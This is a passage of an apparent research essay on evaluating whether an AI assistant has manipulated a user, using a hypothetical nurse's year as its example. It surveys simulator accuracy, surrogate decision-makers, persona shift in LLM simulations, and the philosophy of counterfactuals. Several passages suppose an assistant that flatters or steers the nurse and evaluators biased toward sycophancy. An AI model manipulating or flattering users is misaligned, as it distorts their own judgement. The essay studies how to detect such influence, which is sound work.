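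A more promising method learned from other calls how to combine a twin's impressions with its owner's questionnaire and past ratings. In the planned comparison, adding the twin's impressions raised the prediction's correlation with the owner's rating from 0.204 to 0.260, a gain at the edge of statistical significance. A similar method might help predict the nurse's judgement if she had a long record of verdicts on comparable choices. But few people have left several jobs in several cities and recorded what they thought of each decision.

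How much each of the two sources of error contributes depends on the task. In a pilot study of negotiations, the same method predicted how much people liked each other with a correlation of 0.523 from real transcripts but only 0.159 from simulated ones, so simulating the conversation lost most of the information. A year of decisions about a job involves bargaining with a manager and a landlord as well as friendly talk, so a developer would need to test the simulated events and the simulated verdict separately.

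### Relatives who decide for patients

Doctors already ask people to predict what someone else would have concluded. When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment and has left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to a relative or another *surrogate*, who must choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgement. It is close to counterfactual evaluation, except that the surrogate sets aside the effect of illness on the person's judgement, rather than the effect of an AI.

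To test how well surrogates predict a patient's choices, researchers ask people who can still decide for themselves what treatment they would want in a hypothetical illness, then ask a relative to predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would appoint.

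*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reviews studies involving dementia and other cognitive impairment, and reports a similar median agreement between surrogates and patients of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes in advance makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that such discussions may do little to improve accuracy. But the dementia review includes a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

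Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a single rule applied to every patient. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so years of knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over knowing what most Americans want. Both figures exceed 68% because these cases were easier than average.

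High agreement can also hide a lack of insight into the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that such figures would produce by chance:

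κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, so κ is about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the hardest scenario, joining a clinical trial, κ was −0.02. As with digital twins, accuracy was high mainly because most people wanted the same thing.

Researchers have since proposed *patient preference predictors*, algorithms that estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, though they wanted surrogates to decide how to use the prediction. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests and did not try to predict the patient's wishes. Someone judging the nurse's year must also choose between deciding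 what would be good for her and predicting what she would have thought, since the two may differ.

If a developer asked the nurse's sister to predict what the nurse would have concluded without the assistant's influence, the medical studies suggest she might do little better than someone who knew only what most nurses think. The sister would also have spent the year hearing the nurse's account of events, which the assistant had helped to shape.

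### Predicting lives as well as opinions

A simulator that plays out the nurse's year without the assistant must also predict events, such as whether she gets a new manager or falls ill. The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Teams of researchers used thousands of variables about several thousand American families, covering the period from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

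The best models from 160 teams explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and around 5% or less for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables. In a 2024 follow-up, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor. They concluded that some causes of the outcomes were missing from the data or arose after its collection, while others were too complex to learn from so few cases. More data on each family could therefore remove only part of the error.

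The families' outcomes were six years ahead, whereas the nurse's case covers only one year, and some of that year's events are easy to foresee. But many things that could change her mind, such as a friend's departure, would not appear in her January record either. A developer can give the simulator the year's real events instead of predicting them, but the assistant may have caused some of those events.

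A simulator may make too little use of events even when it is given the right ones. Zhang and Ma had several models predict answers from a study that surveyed the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time barely changed their accuracy, although they usually recognised both. In one wave of the survey, DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whichever details the prompt included. Zhang and Ma read the results as a sign that the models are not very sensitive to time, though some opinions may not have depended much on the date. A simulator with this weakness might predict nearly the same verdict from the nurse in December as in January.

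### The person who was never influenced

All these tests compare predictions with what real people said or did, not with what they would have said without some influence. This is the right test for survey research, but in a counterfactual evaluation it can give a high score to a prediction that includes the influence's effects.

Suppose a simulator has to predict the nurse's wish to leave in December. In the running example, her wish stands at 76 on a 100-point scale, but it would stand at 50 if she had never used the assistant. The evaluator needs the figure of 50, yet the *Twin-2K-500* measure would score a prediction of 50 at only 74% and a prediction of 76 at 100%. A developer who used these scores to choose or train simulators would favour those that reproduced the assistant's influence.

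PRISM-X may contain a mild version of this problem. The share of its participants who used language models every day rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. If that experience changed what some of them wanted from an AI, a simulator that correctly predicted the verdicts they would have given without it would have scored lower. The study also found that people ranked more sycophantic models higher, other things being equal, and that the simulators did so to about the same degree. The simulators therefore predicted this preference well, but an evaluator that shared it would approve of an assistant that flattered the nurse.

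The medical studies have a similar gap. Shalowitz and colleagues note that nobody can determine what patients want while they are incapacitated, so researchers ask people who can still answer about hypothetical scenarios. The 68% figure therefore measures how well relatives predict what someone says about an imagined illness. By December, researchers could no longer ask the uninfluenced nurse even a hypothetical question.

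## Can a language model simulate the same person without the AI?

A developer can still ask a simulator that question, most obviously by giving it the nurse's January record, adding that she never used an AI assistant, and asking what she thinks in December. But language models learn from text about people who had their own reasons for using or avoiding AI, so the added sentence is also evidence about what kind of nurse she is, and the simulator may predict the views of a different nurse.

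### Not using an assistant and having it removed

Statisticians distinguish *conditioning* from *intervening*. Let A be 1 if a person uses the assistant and 0 if not, and let Y be the outcome. Conditioning on A = 0 means looking only at people who did not use the assistant, and P(Y | A = 0) describes their outcomes. Intervening means removing the assistant from a person's life while leaving her earlier history unchanged, and P(Y | do(A = 0)) describes the outcomes that would follow. The two distributions can differ if people choose for themselves whether to use the assistant, but they agree if a coin toss decides.

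Suppose half the nurses who fit our nurse's January record are restless and half are settled. Without an assistant, the restless nurses would end the year at 60 on the 100-point scale of how much they want to leave, and the settled ones at 40. Using an assistant adds 26 points for both groups. Restless nurses are more likely to use one, so they make up 80% of users and 20% of non-users.

| Group | Share who are restless | Average wish to leave |
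|---|---|---|
| All the nurses, with the assistant removed | 50% | 50 |
| All the nurses, with the assistant provided | 50% | 76 |
| Nurses who chose not to use it | 20% | 44 |
| Nurses who chose to use it | 80% | 82 |

The first two averages match the nurse's own figures in the running example. A model that had learned all this perfectly would still put a nurse "who never used an assistant" at 44. The gap between users and non-users would then be 38 points instead of 26, with the extra 12 points coming from comparing different nurses. More text of the same kind would not help, because 44 is the correct answer to a question about non-users.

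### A price that changed the shopper

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) found this problem in simulated shopping. The researchers had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. Simulated customers who faced a higher price also reported having paid more the last time, although changing today's price can't change what a customer paid before. The model also gave higher prices for competing products. As the price rose, willingness to buy fell among about 1,000 real people surveyed, but it first rose and then fell among the simulated customers.

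Gui and Toubia trace the error to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that the price happens to be $5 or that an experimenter set it there. The two meanings call for different answers, so no model, however capable, can get both right from the same words. "She never used an assistant" is ambiguous in the same way. Leaving AI out of the prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because the simulator may then portray her as having used an assistant, as many nurses do.

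One remedy is to describe the person and the setting in more detail, so the model has less to fill in. When Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal characteristics in the prompt from 14 to 30, the simulator's accuracy improved at first and then got worse. The model can also give too much weight to a detail. When the prompt included a competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise, which real shoppers don't do.

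The researchers prefer to fix this by telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was random and that the customer did not know this. For GPT-4o mini, this reduced the average error in the predicted probability of buying from 0.532 to 0.397. That is still poor, since always predicting 50% would never be off by more than 0.5. Errors were much smaller after the researchers trained the model on real answers about other kinds of product, and explaining the experiment in both training and testing reduced them from 0.134 to 0.113. The new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's answer as an expert instead of playing the customer, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. For the nurse, this method would mean telling the model that an experimenter had chosen her at random to go without an assistant for the year.

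### One description, two different people

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give a general account of the problem and apply it to conversations with AI agents. Let L be the attributes in the simulator's instructions, such as age and sex, and X the person's full set of attributes, most of which the instructions leave out. In a randomised experiment with real people, the expected response to condition a is

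E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | L) dX.

The simulator instead produces

E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | A = a, L) dX.

The first term inside each integral is the response of a person with attributes X. The second is the mix of people who fit the description. In the real experiment, this mix is the same in every condition because people already have their attributes when they enter it. A language model is given the condition while some attributes are still unspecified, and it fills them in to match the condition. In the nurse's case, P(X | L) is an even split between restless and settled nurses, while P(X | A = a, L) is 80% restless with the assistant and 20% restless without it.

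Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two AI health coaches and a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. One coach asks about his exercise in technical terms, and the simulator may play a serious athlete. The other talks about physical activity more generally, and the simulator may play someone less active. If the less active man is happier with his coach, that coach may be better, or the man may be easier to please.

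This is a *treatment-dependent persona shift*, which Lin and colleagues call user drift. It differs from persona drift because a simulator could play the athlete with perfect consistency and still be simulating the wrong person for the comparison. They show that the simulated effect equals the true effect plus a bias from the change of people. For the nurse, the simulated effect of 38 is the true effect of 26 plus a bias of 12. The bias can also be negative, which makes a manipulative assistant look safer than it is.

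A longer interaction gives the simulator more material from which to infer the wrong person. Suppose it starts with even odds that the nurse is restless rather than settled, and treats each week's messages from the assistant as 10% more likely if she is restless. After n weeks, the odds that she is restless are 1.1ⁿ to 1, or about 2.6 to 1 after ten weeks and 142 to 1 after 52. By December the simulator would almost certainly be simulating a restless nurse, even though her January record favoured neither kind.

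### Checking attributes that should stay the same

Nobody can list all the attributes a simulator has filled in, but a developer can ask about some of them. Lin and colleagues use *negative control outcomes*, which are attributes that the condition should not affect, such as race or citizenship. They ask the simulated person about these after each condition and compare the answers using the total variation distance:

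TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers z. If 70% of the simulated nurses with the assistant report that they had looked for another job before January, and 50% of those without it do, the distance is 0.2. The assistant cannot have changed what happened before she first used it, so the two groups contain different nurses.

The researchers tested six models in three settings. In one, the simulated person read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In the other two, an AI agent discussed a book or a film favourably or unfavourably, and the simulated person then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most tests used 100 descriptions, each with 30 trials per condition.

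Before any correction, the distances were substantial across models and settings, though they varied widely in the book and film tests. Small samples will show some distance even if they come from identical populations. For a yes-or-no attribute with even odds, the average difference would be about 0.10 with 30 trials each, and about 0.25 with the five trials used for Gemini 3 Flash. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) therefore treat comparing copies within the same condition as a precondition for interpreting any difference between conditions.

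Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models shift more, because they are better at inferring a person from context. The evidence is mixed. The two oldest and smallest models barely shifted in the film test, but one of them, Gemma-3-4B, shifted more than any other model in the survey.

Their correction fills in the missing attributes and then holds them fixed:

1. Run the simulation under both conditions and measure the distance.
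2. If it is too large, ask the simulated people in both conditions about further attributes.
3. For each description, pick one set of answers at random from the two conditions combined, and add it to the instructions for both.
4. Start again with the longer description, and stop when the distance is small enough or the budget runs out.

The researchers added up to 26 attributes, two at a time. In the survey, adding general facts such as income and education at first increased the distance for several models, but the distance eventually fell, and it fell further once the researchers added questions closely related to immigration. In the book and film tests, the correction clearly helped some models but did little for others, especially GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects of the statements and recommendations changed over the first few rounds and then stabilized, which suggests that the original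 estimates came partly from comparing different people.

A stable estimate can still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues did not run the same experiments on real people to check theirs. Some of the attributes they added could be effects of the condition. For example, one question asked whether the simulated person believed that US borders were secure, and a statement about border security might well influence that belief. Holding the answer fixed would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. A developer who fixed the nurse's answer to "How tired are you of your job?" would make the same mistake, because the assistant may have led her to feel tired of it, so questions about the time before January are safer.

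Even a perfect correction would not recover how this particular nurse would have answered without the assistant. Kutzner and colleagues point out that running two copies of one description estimates an average effect for everyone who matches it. In the example of the two kinds of nurse, the corrected answer without the assistant is 50, although every nurse in the group would answer either 40 or 60.

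### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether a developer can avoid these problems by choosing the simulator whose answers most resemble those of real people. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries were given one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models simulated every participant from a profile of that person. The outcomes, all scored from 0 to 100, were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by how many trees participants earned in a task.

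Li and Ji compared the models with two conventional statistical models fitted to human answers. They measured how far the predicted answers were from each person's real answers, and how far the predicted effects were from the real average effects.

| Type of model | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
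| Conventional models | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The language models were only 1.07 times as far off on answers, but 2.10 times as far off on effects. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a rank correlation of 0.10. Noise in the human results may partly explain this weak correlation. Each of the 62 countries had only about 80 people in each of the 12 conditions, so chance alone could easily shift a measured effect by several points.

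The results for prompts are harder to attribute to noise. Showing the models real answers from six similar people made their predicted answers more accurate, but it increased the error in their estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Prompting the models to reason through a person's values and beliefs first reduced the error in estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations, but it did not consistently make the predicted answers more accurate. A developer who chose the prompt that gave more accurate answers would therefore have chosen the worse one for estimating influence.

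For example, the nurse's true scores are 76 with the assistant and 50 without it. A simulator that predicts 86 and 60 is ten points off both times but gets the effect, 26, right. One that predicts 71 and 55 is five points off each time but puts the effect at 16. The first simulator is more useful here because the developer can observe the real 76 and subtract the predicted effect to get the correct 50. Subtracting the second simulator's predicted effect gives 60.

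The simulated people's actions also matched their beliefs far more closely than real people's do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants, 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's basic simulations, and 0.75 with the prompt about values and beliefs. If an assistant made the nurse complain more about her job, a simulator with this fault might predict that the assistant had also made her much more likely to resign.

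Li and Ji found no consistent relationship between how realistic the simulated answers were and how accurate the simulated effects were in two further experiments, with 20,785 people in total. But all three experiments concerned climate change, and the language models were lightweight ones that a developer would probably not choose today. Gui and Toubia cite a more encouraging comparison by Hewitt and colleagues across 70 American studies, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, though they were too large. Simulators may therefore be good at ranking short messages by their average effect, but the nurse's case requires predicting the size of an effect on one person after a year of conversation.

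### Going back to January

A developer could also give a model the nurse's full record and have it work out what she would have been like without the assistant. In an appendix to their 2022 work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues distinguish two easily confused tasks. Predicting forward means estimating how a user's preferences will develop if a new system takes over now, while counterfactual estimation asks how they would have developed if the new system had been there from the start.

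Predicting forward from December would show what happens to a nurse at 76 after she stops using the assistant. She might stay near 76, and the developer would then conclude that removing the assistant makes no difference. Carroll and colleagues warn that forward prediction can miss harm in this way when earlier systems have already pushed users to extremes.

Their method for the counterfactual task has two steps. One model uses the later record to estimate the user's initial preferences, u₀. A second model starts from that estimate and simulates the user's history under the alternative system, π′. Written as a formula,

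P(uₜ under π′ | record) ≈ Σ P(uₜ under π′ | u₀) · P(u₀ | record),

where the sum runs over the possible initial preferences.

Both steps are difficult in the nurse's case. If she writes in November that she can't bear night shifts, she may have felt that way in January, or the assistant may have encouraged the feeling since. A developer who saved her January answers would have much better evidence. The second step can't be tested directly, because the data never include the same user's history with another system. Carroll and colleagues train the second model to reproduce users' actual histories, so its predictions may be poor if those histories would have been very different under the alternative system.

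The method also loses information, because only the initial preferences pass from the first step to the second. It drops the rest of the user's state of mind, such as what she expects to happen next, and anything the record reveals about later events. The nurse's new manager would have arrived with or without the assistant, but a simulation that starts from her January preferences would have no basis for including him. Carroll and colleagues did not test the full procedure in their experiments, because their random recommender allowed a shortcut.

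### Running out of comparable people

Any estimate of life without the assistant has to draw on people who lived without one. Statisticians call this requirement *positivity*. For each condition a, and each combination of attributes l that the analysis needs to take into account,

P(A = a | L = l) > 0.

Among people with similar histories, there must be some who use the assistant and some who don't. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) explains that without both groups, the estimate must extrapolate beyond the data, which can make it unstable or misleading.

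*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes two kinds of failure, in which a condition is either possible for a group but missing from the data, or impossible by nature. For example, nurses who never use AI may become rare, but if a hospital builds AI into its rota and patient-notes software, nobody can work there without AI. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) treats the effect as undefined for a group that cannot experience one of the conditions. Researchers can restrict a study to groups in which both conditions occur, but they then answer a question about those groups, which may not include the nurse.

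People willing to work without AI are already hard to recruit in some occupations. The research organisation METR (2026) reported that more software developers were declining to join its study of AI's effect on productivity because they didn't want to work without AI. METR believes this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. Those who still agree to go without AI may differ from the rest in ways that affect the results.

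Detailed descriptions also make similar people harder to find. Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 nurses, of whom 500 (5%) never use AI. Matching these non-users to our nurse on five yes-or-no attributes divides them into 32 groups, averaging about 16 people each. Matching on ten attributes creates 1,024 groups, with an average of one non-user for every two groups. Each added attribute helps rule out nurses who differ from her, but makes it more likely that nobody is left to compare her with.

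Text from before AI assistants became common describes plenty of nurses who never used one. Those nurses also faced different rents, wages and staffing, so a simulator that relied on that text might give our nurse the conditions of several years ago as well as removing her assistant. A conventional analysis would at least show if the data included no similar nurses, whereas a language model gives a fluent answer whether it has learned from thousands of them or none.

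## After lives diverge, is there a fact about what the person would have concluded?

A fluent answer about the nurse's year without the assistant could also fail because there is no fact for it to match. The running example assumes that she would have ended that year at exactly 50 on the 100-point scale. For a real person, this kind of assumption can go wrong in three ways.

What the nurse would have concluded about the move may be *unknown*. Perhaps she disliked night shifts enough that she would have approved however the year had gone, but nobody recorded how strong the dislike was. Her verdict may instead be *indeterminate*, if she would have approved in some of the years she could have had and objected in others, and nothing makes one of those years the one that would have happened. Or the real nurse's verdict may have *no counterpart*, because she judges the new city after living there,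 and a nurse who never moved has no such experience to judge from. Better data can reveal an unknown verdict, but they can't settle an indeterminate one or supply experience that the other nurse never had.

Indeterminacy can also come from the person herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may not have a complete ranking of their options. The nurse may care about both her career and living near her sister without having settled how much of one she would give up for the other, in which case asking her would partly create the verdict.

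### The most similar year without the assistant

"If the nurse had never used the assistant, she would have objected to the move" is a *counterfactual*. Most philosophers analyse counterfactuals in the style of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. As the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, "if A, then C would" is roughly true when, of all the possible worlds where A is true, C holds in those most similar to ours. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. For the nurse, one would take every way the year could have gone without the assistant, keep the years most like the real one, and see what she concludes in them. Someone has to decide what counts as similar. Those years should probably include the new manager, but not the nurse's mood in November if the assistant helped to cause it.

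Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about ties. Stalnaker held that no two worlds are equally similar to ours, so a single most similar year gives the answer. Writing A > C for "if A, then C would", at least one of two sentences must then be true:

(A > C) or (A > not-C).

This principle is called *conditional excluded middle*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes Lewis's objection to it, which uses the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. It doesn't seem true that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, or that if they had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French, because either change would have made them compatriots.

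A year of someone's life contains many such ties. Suppose two possible versions of the year without the assistant are equally similar to the real one. In one, the rota puts the nurse on shift with a colleague who loves the new city, and by December she approves of moving there. In the other, she works with someone else and objects. On Lewis's account, it is false that she would have approved and false that she would have objected. Stalnaker treats "similar" as vague. Each way of making it precise picks out one of the two years, so it is true that she would have either approved or objected, but neither answer is definitely true.

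This dispute affects how a developer should read an evaluator's output. Suppose the developer asks "Would she have approved?" and the evaluator answers no. Recording that answer as an objection depends on Stalnaker's principle. On Lewis's account, the correct answer is also no when she could have gone either way.

Stalnaker's side has a good argument from probability. Most people think it 50% likely that a fair coin nobody flipped would have landed heads, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. The two can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to 100%, and the probability that neither is true is zero. Someone who accepts this can read "60%" as the probability that the nurse would have approved. Someone who agrees with Lewis has to read it as meaning that she would have had a 60% chance of approving.

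### A year of small chances

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek takes the more radical position that a claim about what would have happened can be false even if that outcome was nearly certain. He starts from two stories by Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and somebody runs off with it before they see how it landed. One of them has guessed right, though they will never know which. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker is inclined to say that neither is right. Hájek thinks both are plainly wrong, because the coin would have had a chance of landing heads, but there is no fact about how it would have landed. If the nurse wrote an opinion in a diary that was later lost, there is still a fact about what she wrote, as there is about the coin that landed unseen. Her year without the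 assistant never happened, so it is more like the toss that never took place.

Hájek argues that even a very high probability of an outcome doesn't make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose the year without the assistant would contain four small chance events a week, such as whether a colleague calls in sick, and each is 99% likely to go the usual way. If "very likely" were enough for "would", each of the year's 208 events would go the usual way, and so all of them would. But the chance that all of them do is 0.99^208, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance that at least one does not. If anything above 85% counts as very likely, the same rule implies that at least one event would not go the usual way, which contradicts the first conclusion. Hájek makes the argument with 100 million tosses of a biased coin, and shows that it works for any threshold short of certainty.

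He also argues that if the nurse might have objected, it is false that she would have approved, because "would" rules out what "might" leaves open. Over a whole year, there is almost always something that might have changed her mind. Stalnaker replies that "might" in such sentences expresses what the speaker doesn't know, so "she might have objected" means that, for all anyone knows, she would have. On this reading, "she would have approved, and she might have objected" sounds odd only in the way that "it's raining and it might not be raining" does.

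The words "without the assistant" also leave open what the nurse would have done instead. *Unspecific antecedents* discusses sentences like "if Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction", which seems to imply the same about red wine. Hájek uses such implications to support his scepticism. Similarly, "if she hadn't used the assistant, she would have objected" seems to imply that she would have objected whether she had seen a careers adviser or talked only to her sister, and a single exception would make the general sentence false.

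The opposite extreme is the view that a complete fact about the other year always exists. On this view, for any supposition, one particular world would have come about. *Contra counterfactism*, in which Hájek rejects the view, attributes versions of it to several philosophers, including Hawthorne, Moss and Stefánsson. If the view is right, there is a fact about what verdict the nurse would have reached, but we don't know it. This would be little practical help to a developer, who would still have only the chances to go on.

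Hájek's conclusion is less of a problem for counterfactual evaluation than it seems. He allows that the circumstances of a hypothetical coin toss may fix the chance of heads, and he thinks most ordinary counterfactuals are reasonable to assert even though they are false. A developer can therefore ask how likely the nurse would have been to approve. At 99%, "she would have approved" is a harmless simplification, but at 60% it hides a large chance that she would not have. Hájek's arguments from chance assume that everyday events are truly chancy, as quantum mechanics suggests. But even in a deterministic world, "without the assistant" would not describe the start of the year precisely enough to determine how it ended.

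### A life she has never lived

Knowing the chances doesn't give the nurse who never moved any experience of the new city. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) makes a similar point about deciding whether to have a child. To choose rationally, a person has to estimate the value of each outcome. If she chooses by asking what having a child would be like for her, that value depends on what the experience is like, which she can't know until she has had it.

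Paul compares a woman deciding whether to have a child to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees red, she can't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*. Having a child is often *personally transformative* too, since it may replace a person's core preferences. Paul concludes that it is not rational to decide whether to have a child based on what it would be like.

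Part of this argument carries over to the nurse. The version of her who stayed could read that the real nurse swims before work and misses her sister on Sundays, but she wouldn't know how that life feels. A fuller account would not entirely solve this, just as lectures about red did not teach Mary what seeing red is like. Transformation can also be slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can change someone through small steps, such as a coffee and then a dinner, none of which is transformative alone. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up in this way over long periods. An assistant that shifts the nurse by half a point a week could have a similar effect.

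But moving to another city is much less new to the nurse than colour is to Mary. The nurse already knows about night shifts, loneliness and paying rent. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that resemblances to familiar experiences can give people partial knowledge of a new one, often enough to estimate how desirable they would find it. Paul replies to such objections that an experience isn't transformative for someone who already knows enough about it, so her argument may apply to some nurses and not others. Paul's argument also concerns the value of what a life is like, so the nurse who stayed can still judge whether the assistant misstated the rents.

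A developer might look for a judge who has had the experience without the influence, such as the nurse as she would have been if her hospital had transferred her to the new city. Her verdict could still mislead, as two cases in Pettigrew (2018), *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggest. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months, and she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably bond with that child and prefer having them to having any other. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. She will wish she had written it if she doesn't, but writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't bothered.

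Living with a choice can therefore lead someone to approve of it or regret it, regardless of its merits. The transferred nurse might grow attached to the new city, as Deborah would grow attached to her child. The transferred nurse's approval would then be weak evidence that the assistant had advised the real nurse well.

### Treating future values as uncertain

Pettigrew answers Paul by treating a person's own future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. A prospective parent who can't imagine parenthood can still ask parents how much they value it. In his simplified example, 10% of parents value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. The expected value is

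0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If remaining childless is worth 0, the average counts against having a child, although 70% of parents value it positively.

This method doesn't require knowing what the experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience but nobody can describe it. Someone who knows this can rationally choose to look. A simulator could likewise estimate how the nurse would value the new city from what other nurses reported after similar moves.

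Paul objects that a person who relies on other people's testimony in this way is alienated from her own decision. This matters less for an evaluator, which judges the assistant's work and does not choose for the nurse. Sarah Moss's objection applies more readily to an evaluator. Figures for all parents may not hold for adoptive parents, for example, and someone who can't rule out such differences doesn't know the chances in her own case. A nurse with an ill parent at home would have the same doubt about figures for nurses in general.

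Pettigrew also proposes that people whose values will change should choose by taking a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves value each option. For example, Aneri is choosing between police work, which she now values at 3, and conservation work, which she values at 5. Police work would change her values until she valued it at 10, while conservation work would leave them unchanged. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α, police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

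The rule is reasonable for Aneri's own choice but risky for judging an assistant. If an assistant had raised the value from 3 to 10 by persuading her, the same sum would reward the persuasion. A developer could give no weight to selves the assistant had shaped, but would first have to identify them. The rule also needs a common scale for the values of different selves, which is hard to justify. Paul adds that the rule treats a person's future selves like other people.

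### Giving the judge full information

If the nurse who stayed knows too little, we could imagine a version of her who knows everything relevant. Some philosophers define a person's good by what such a version of them would want, because people often want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. On Peter Railton's account, which Shemmer (2011) examines in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, what is good for me is what my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want.

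Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. To compare possible lives, the informed self would need to know what each is like to live, but some lives depend on not knowing about others. Someone who remembers many ways of living can't experience what it is like to be an Amish person who has never known an alternative. If she experiences the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how she could compare them fairly once the memories return.

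Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. How a person responds to information depends on her character and point of view, and taking in so many lives would change both. The result might be someone whose wishes have no special authority over the original person.

These objections apply only partly to a counterfactual evaluator, because it needs to compare two lives rather than all possible lives. It also aims to find out what the nurse would have concluded, which can be evidence of manipulation even if it doesn't define what is good for her. But the problem in the Amish example also arises with two lives. If staying suited the nurse partly because she never thought about what she was missing, a judge who remembers the new city can't experience staying that way.

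Rosati's worry about authority becomes more serious as the developer gives the evaluator more information. Telling the January nurse what her new flat costs corrects her ignorance, but having her absorb a year of disappointments and small pleasures would make her more like the December nurse, whose judgement the developer wanted to check.

### Much longer reflection

Two proposals for advanced AI rely on counterfactual histories far longer than a year. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In 2012, Paul Christiano proposed *indirect normativity*, which defines an AI's goal as what a hypothetical person would settle on after reflecting for a very long time in an isolated virtual environment with vast computing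 power.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to sometimes give unpredictable results, which he called *spread*, and he wanted the AI to act mainly where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Christiano instead specifies the reflection as a mathematical process, so it has a definite result even if nobody can compute it. But someone has to choose the starting point and the virtual environment, and a slightly different choice might change the result.

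In the nurse's case, acting only where alternative versions of her agree is more useful than Christiano's approach. His approach would need an exact description of her in January, and it would isolate her from the manager, friends and sister who would have shaped her real opinion.

### Questions that contradict the record

A counterfactual question can also fail because its premise conflicts with the data. The probability of a verdict C given a premise B is

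P(C | B) = P(C and B) / P(B).

The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, both parts of that fraction are zero and it is undefined, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns against assumptions that contradict the data.

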